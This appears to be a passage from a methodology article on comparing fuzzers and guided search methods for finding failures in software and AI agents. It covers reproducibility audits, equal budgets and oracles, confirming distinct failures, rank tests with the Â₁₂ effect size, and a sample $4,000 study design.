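Some habits had improved. Only 14% of these papers failed to state the number of repetitions, compared with 53% in the first audit, although the two audits selected papers differently. Most papers ran at least one experiment for 24 hours, as Klees and colleagues had recommended. Researchers seem to have adopted the easiest advice to follow, and often skipped the statistical analysis needed to judge whether a difference was real.

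Schloegel and colleagues also tried to reproduce results from eight papers and could not fully support the claims they checked. They chose papers that had caught their attention during the review, so the results don't show how common such problems are. The eight included DARWIN, FuzzJIT, and MemLock, which looks for inputs that exhaust a program's memory. On three programs, MemLock produced many more "unique" crashes than AFL, but those crashes came from three bugs, while AFL found four. On one program, MemLock found the claimed crashes only after Schloegel and colleagues lowered the memory limit, a setting in the released code that the paper didn't mention.

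Many fuzzing papers also count CVEs, which are public identifiers for security flaws, as a sign of practical value. Schloegel and colleagues checked 339 CVEs from 35 papers. Developers had fixed or at least acknowledged 43% and ignored 20%. Another 11% were invalid, and the details of 26% were not yet public. The number of failures in an agent paper is equally weak evidence if nobody has confirmed them.

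*UNIFUZZ* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2020) tested whether published rankings hold up by running eight well-known fuzzers on the same 20 programs. No fuzzer beat the others on all 20, contrary to the impression given by the fuzzers' own papers.

### What to report

Each method should have the same total budget, including any time or money spent on guidance, because a higher hit rate may not make up for slower or more expensive tests. In four of the eight fuzzing papers with unequal resources, the new method had the same running time as its competitors plus uncounted preparation time, such as time for an initial analysis of the program. An agent paper would make the same mistake if it didn't count the tokens a language model used to plan the search.

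Comparisons should also count the resources used for tuning. Each method that needs tuning should get the same allowance, and researchers should tune on tasks that aren't in the final comparison. Otherwise they may pick settings that happen to suit the test tasks. It helps to report tuning separately, since a tester who uses the method many times tunes it only once.

Every method in a comparison needs the same oracle, as the retest of MORLOT in CARLA showed. A similar problem arose in fuzzing, where FishFuzz's developers measured coverage with a version of each program that contained extra checking code. Only FishFuzz had kept inputs because they reached new parts of that code. On one program, FishFuzz had 8.44% more coverage than its competitor by this measurement, but 1.69% more when Schloegel and colleagues used a standard version of the program.

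Readers can judge how hard the problem was from the failure rate on a random sample. A sample of 1,000 runs often estimates this rate precisely enough. If the 1.1% that Kang and colleagues measured for the MountainCar agent came from 11 failures in 1,000 runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.6% to 2%.

A discovery curve plots the number of failures found against the budget spent, and can show that the best method depends on when the tester stops. In Kang and colleagues' BipedalWalker experiment, random sampling found 9% more crashes than QDFuzz in 12 hours. But the area under QDFuzz's curve was 12% larger, so QDFuzz must have led for part of the time before random sampling overtook it. A tester with a shorter budget might therefore prefer QDFuzz. Klees and colleagues saw a clearer reversal on *nm* with a different set of starting files. After six hours, AFLFast had found a median of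 four crashes and AFL none, but after 24 hours AFL led by 14 to 8. Both differences were statistically significant.

The curve should show the number of confirmed, distinct failures, which requires re-running each failure and checking its cause. In security tests of a tool-using agent, Bhatt and colleagues found that 70% to 90% of alerts were false alarms. When they increased parallel searches from 20 to 100, the number of confirmed attacks kept growing, but all the attacks belonged to the same four types.

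Counting distinct failures is difficult even for ordinary programs. Klees and colleagues collected 57,142 inputs that crashed one program and that AFL counted as unique. They applied the program's later bug fixes one at a time and recorded which crashes each fix removed. Nine fixes removed all of them. AFLFast had found many more of these "unique" crashes than AFL, but was only slightly more likely to find more bugs in a given run.

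### Repeated runs, rank tests and effect sizes

A guided search gives different results each time, so comparing methods requires repeating the whole search with new random seeds. A single search with 200 agent runs is one observation of how well the method works. Arcuri and Briand reviewed 16 software engineering papers from 2009 that used randomized algorithms, and found that about half relied on a single run of the algorithm and only five used any statistical test. They recommend at least 1,000 runs of each algorithm on each problem, or an explanation of why that was impossible.

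Averages can mislead because search times are often very uneven. Suppose random sampling has a 1% chance of finding a failure on each test, while a guided search always finds one on its 80th test. Random sampling needs 100 tests on average, so the guided search looks better, but random sampling finishes first 55% of the time.

Arcuri and Briand recommend the Mann-Whitney U-test, which ranks the results of both methods together and checks whether one method's results tend to rank higher. They pair it with the effect size Â₁₂, which estimates the probability that one method beats the other in a randomly chosen pair of runs, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means neither has an advantage.

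Suppose five guided searches find 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9 distinct failures, and five random searches find 2, 4, 4, 5 and 7. There are 25 ways to pair a guided search with a random one. The guided search that found 3 beats one random search. The one that found 5 beats three and ties with one, for 3.5 points. The others beat four, five and five. The total is 18.5, so

Â₁₂ = 18.5 / 25 = 0.74.

The same value follows from the ranks. Let *R*₁ be the sum of the guided searches' ranks among all ten results, *m* the number of guided searches and *n* the number of random ones. Tied results share the average of their ranks, so the guided searches have ranks 2, 5.5, 7, 9 and 10, and *R*₁ is 33.5. Then

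Â₁₂ = (*R*₁/*m* − (*m* + 1)/2) / *n* = (33.5/5 − 3) / 5 = 0.74.

Five searches per method are too few to establish a difference as large as an estimated 74% chance of winning. The U-test gives a p-value above 0.2, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur more than a fifth of the time if the methods were equally good.

Three repetitions per method are too few for the U-test to show a significant difference at the usual 0.05 level. Six results can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and only two of those put one method entirely above the other, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.1. Schloegel and colleagues found that 15% of the papers they reviewed had used the U-test with five or fewer repetitions. They recommend at least ten, and suggest permutation or bootstrap tests as alternatives. With three repetitions, however, a permutation test has the same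 minimum p-value because it uses the same 20 arrangements.

To compare two search methods by how many of their runs find at least one failure, Arcuri and Briand recommend Fisher's exact test and the odds ratio. Suppose 9 of 10 guided searches succeed and 4 of 10 random ones do. With 0.5 added to each count to avoid dividing by zero, the odds ratio is (9.5/1.5) / (4.5/6.5), or about 9. The p-value is 0.057, which many researchers would call insignificant. Arcuri and Briand point out that a tester still has to choose a method. If the two take about the same effort, the sensible choice is the one that did better.

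The two guides give different advice on multiple comparisons. If a method is no better than any of five baselines, and the tests are independent, there is a 23% chance that at least one of them gives a p-value below 0.05. Schloegel and colleagues want researchers to correct for this. Arcuri and Briand reject the usual Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, partly because it gives researchers a reason to leave out weak competitors. They prefer to report every p-value and let readers judge. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by naming their main comparison in advance. For a claim about guidance, that comparison should be between the full method and the same mutations with feedback turned off.

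### A study design for $4,000

Suppose each run of the report-writing agent costs 20 cents and the researchers have $4,000. A search that costs $40 can make 200 random runs, or about 192 guided runs if choosing each configuration adds 4%. The budget could be split like this:

| Purpose | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 20 searches | $800 |
| Same mutations, feedback off | 20 searches | $800 |
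| Uniform random sampling | 5 searches | $200 |
| Independent draws from the method's generator | 5 searches | $200 |
| Evenly spread sampling | 5 searches | $200 |
| Strongest simple published method | 5 searches | $200 |
| Re-runs of apparent failures | 4,500 runs | $900 |
| Tuning on other tasks | $350 each for the new and the published method | $700 |

The uniform searches should come first. Their 1,000 random runs give the failure rate and show whether the problem is hard enough to be worth studying. The re-run budget covers three more runs of each of 1,500 apparent failures, or 25 per search. If there are more than 1,500, the researchers can re-run the same percentage of each method's failures, chosen at random. Whoever sorts the confirmed failures into types shouldn't know which method found them.

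The two versions of the new method get most of the searches because the difference between them is probably the smallest. Suppose the version without feedback finds an average of 10 confirmed failures per search, with a standard deviation of 4. With 20 searches each, the study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 3.7 failures. At that difference, the full method would find more failures in about three quarters of the pairings. Dividing the 60 searches equally among all six methods would give each only ten and raise the smallest difference the study could reliably detect to about 5.4.

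Five searches are enough for the other baselines only if the gaps are large. Compared with 20 searches of the full method, five can reliably detect a difference of about six failures per search. That is enough if uniform sampling finds four failures per search and the full method finds 14, but not if the goal is to show that the new method is slightly better than the published one. Researchers who want to claim that should move searches from the other baselines to that comparison.

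These figures depend heavily on how much results vary between searches. In one setting, Bhatt and colleagues measured an average of 4.6 alerts with a standard deviation of 6.0. At that level, 20 searches per version could reliably detect only a difference of about 5.6 alerts, which would more than double the average. Detecting a 25% improvement on 10 failures, with the original standard deviation of 4, would take more than 40 searches per version.

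When failures are rare, a small number of searches can reveal only large differences between versions. If most searches find one failure or none, 20 searches per version can distinguish a 25% chance of finding a failure from a 75% chance, but can't reliably distinguish 25% from 50%.

The length of each search should match the budget that users of the method will have. If the researchers cut each search from 200 runs to 100, they could do twice as many searches and get more precise averages. But a genetic search with a population of 20 would get only five generations, and the study would measure how well the method works with 100 runs.

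The $350 spent on tuning the new method would pay for 1,750 random runs. Reporting this lets readers see how many failures a tester could have found by spending that money on random sampling instead.

### When full baselines cost too much

Researchers can reasonably object that all this takes too much time and money. Li, Ji and colleagues calculate that running one fuzzer on one program for a month, with 30 repetitions, takes 21,600 processor hours. At $40 per search, the 1,000 repetitions that Arcuri and Briand recommend would cost $40,000 for each method in the agent study. Arcuri and Briand make an exception for expensive tests, but ask researchers to report how long the experiments took so readers can judge whether more repetitions were feasible.

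Some baselines take little compute because their runs are independent. From one sample of 1,000 uniform random runs, researchers can estimate the failure rate and calculate the expected number of failures at any budget. They can also split the sample into batches of 200 to show how the number of distinct failures grows. The same methods apply to independent draws from the method's own generator. Only methods whose later tests depend on earlier ones need many complete searches.

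A cheaper study could therefore make 1,000 uniform runs and 1,000 independent draws from the generator, then run ten searches with feedback and ten without. These 6,000 runs would cost $1,200. Re-running failures at the same rate as before would cost $450, and tuning the new method $350, for a total of $2,000. The study would still separate the effects of the task, the generator and the guidance, but it could reliably detect a gain from guidance only if the gain were about 50% or more.

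If researchers compare guided search only with random sampling, they can't claim that it works better than evenly spread sampling or the strongest published method. If they can run only a few guided searches, they can still publish the confirmed failures, which may be useful to the agent's developers. They should then describe the search as how they found those failures, without claiming that it works better than random sampling.
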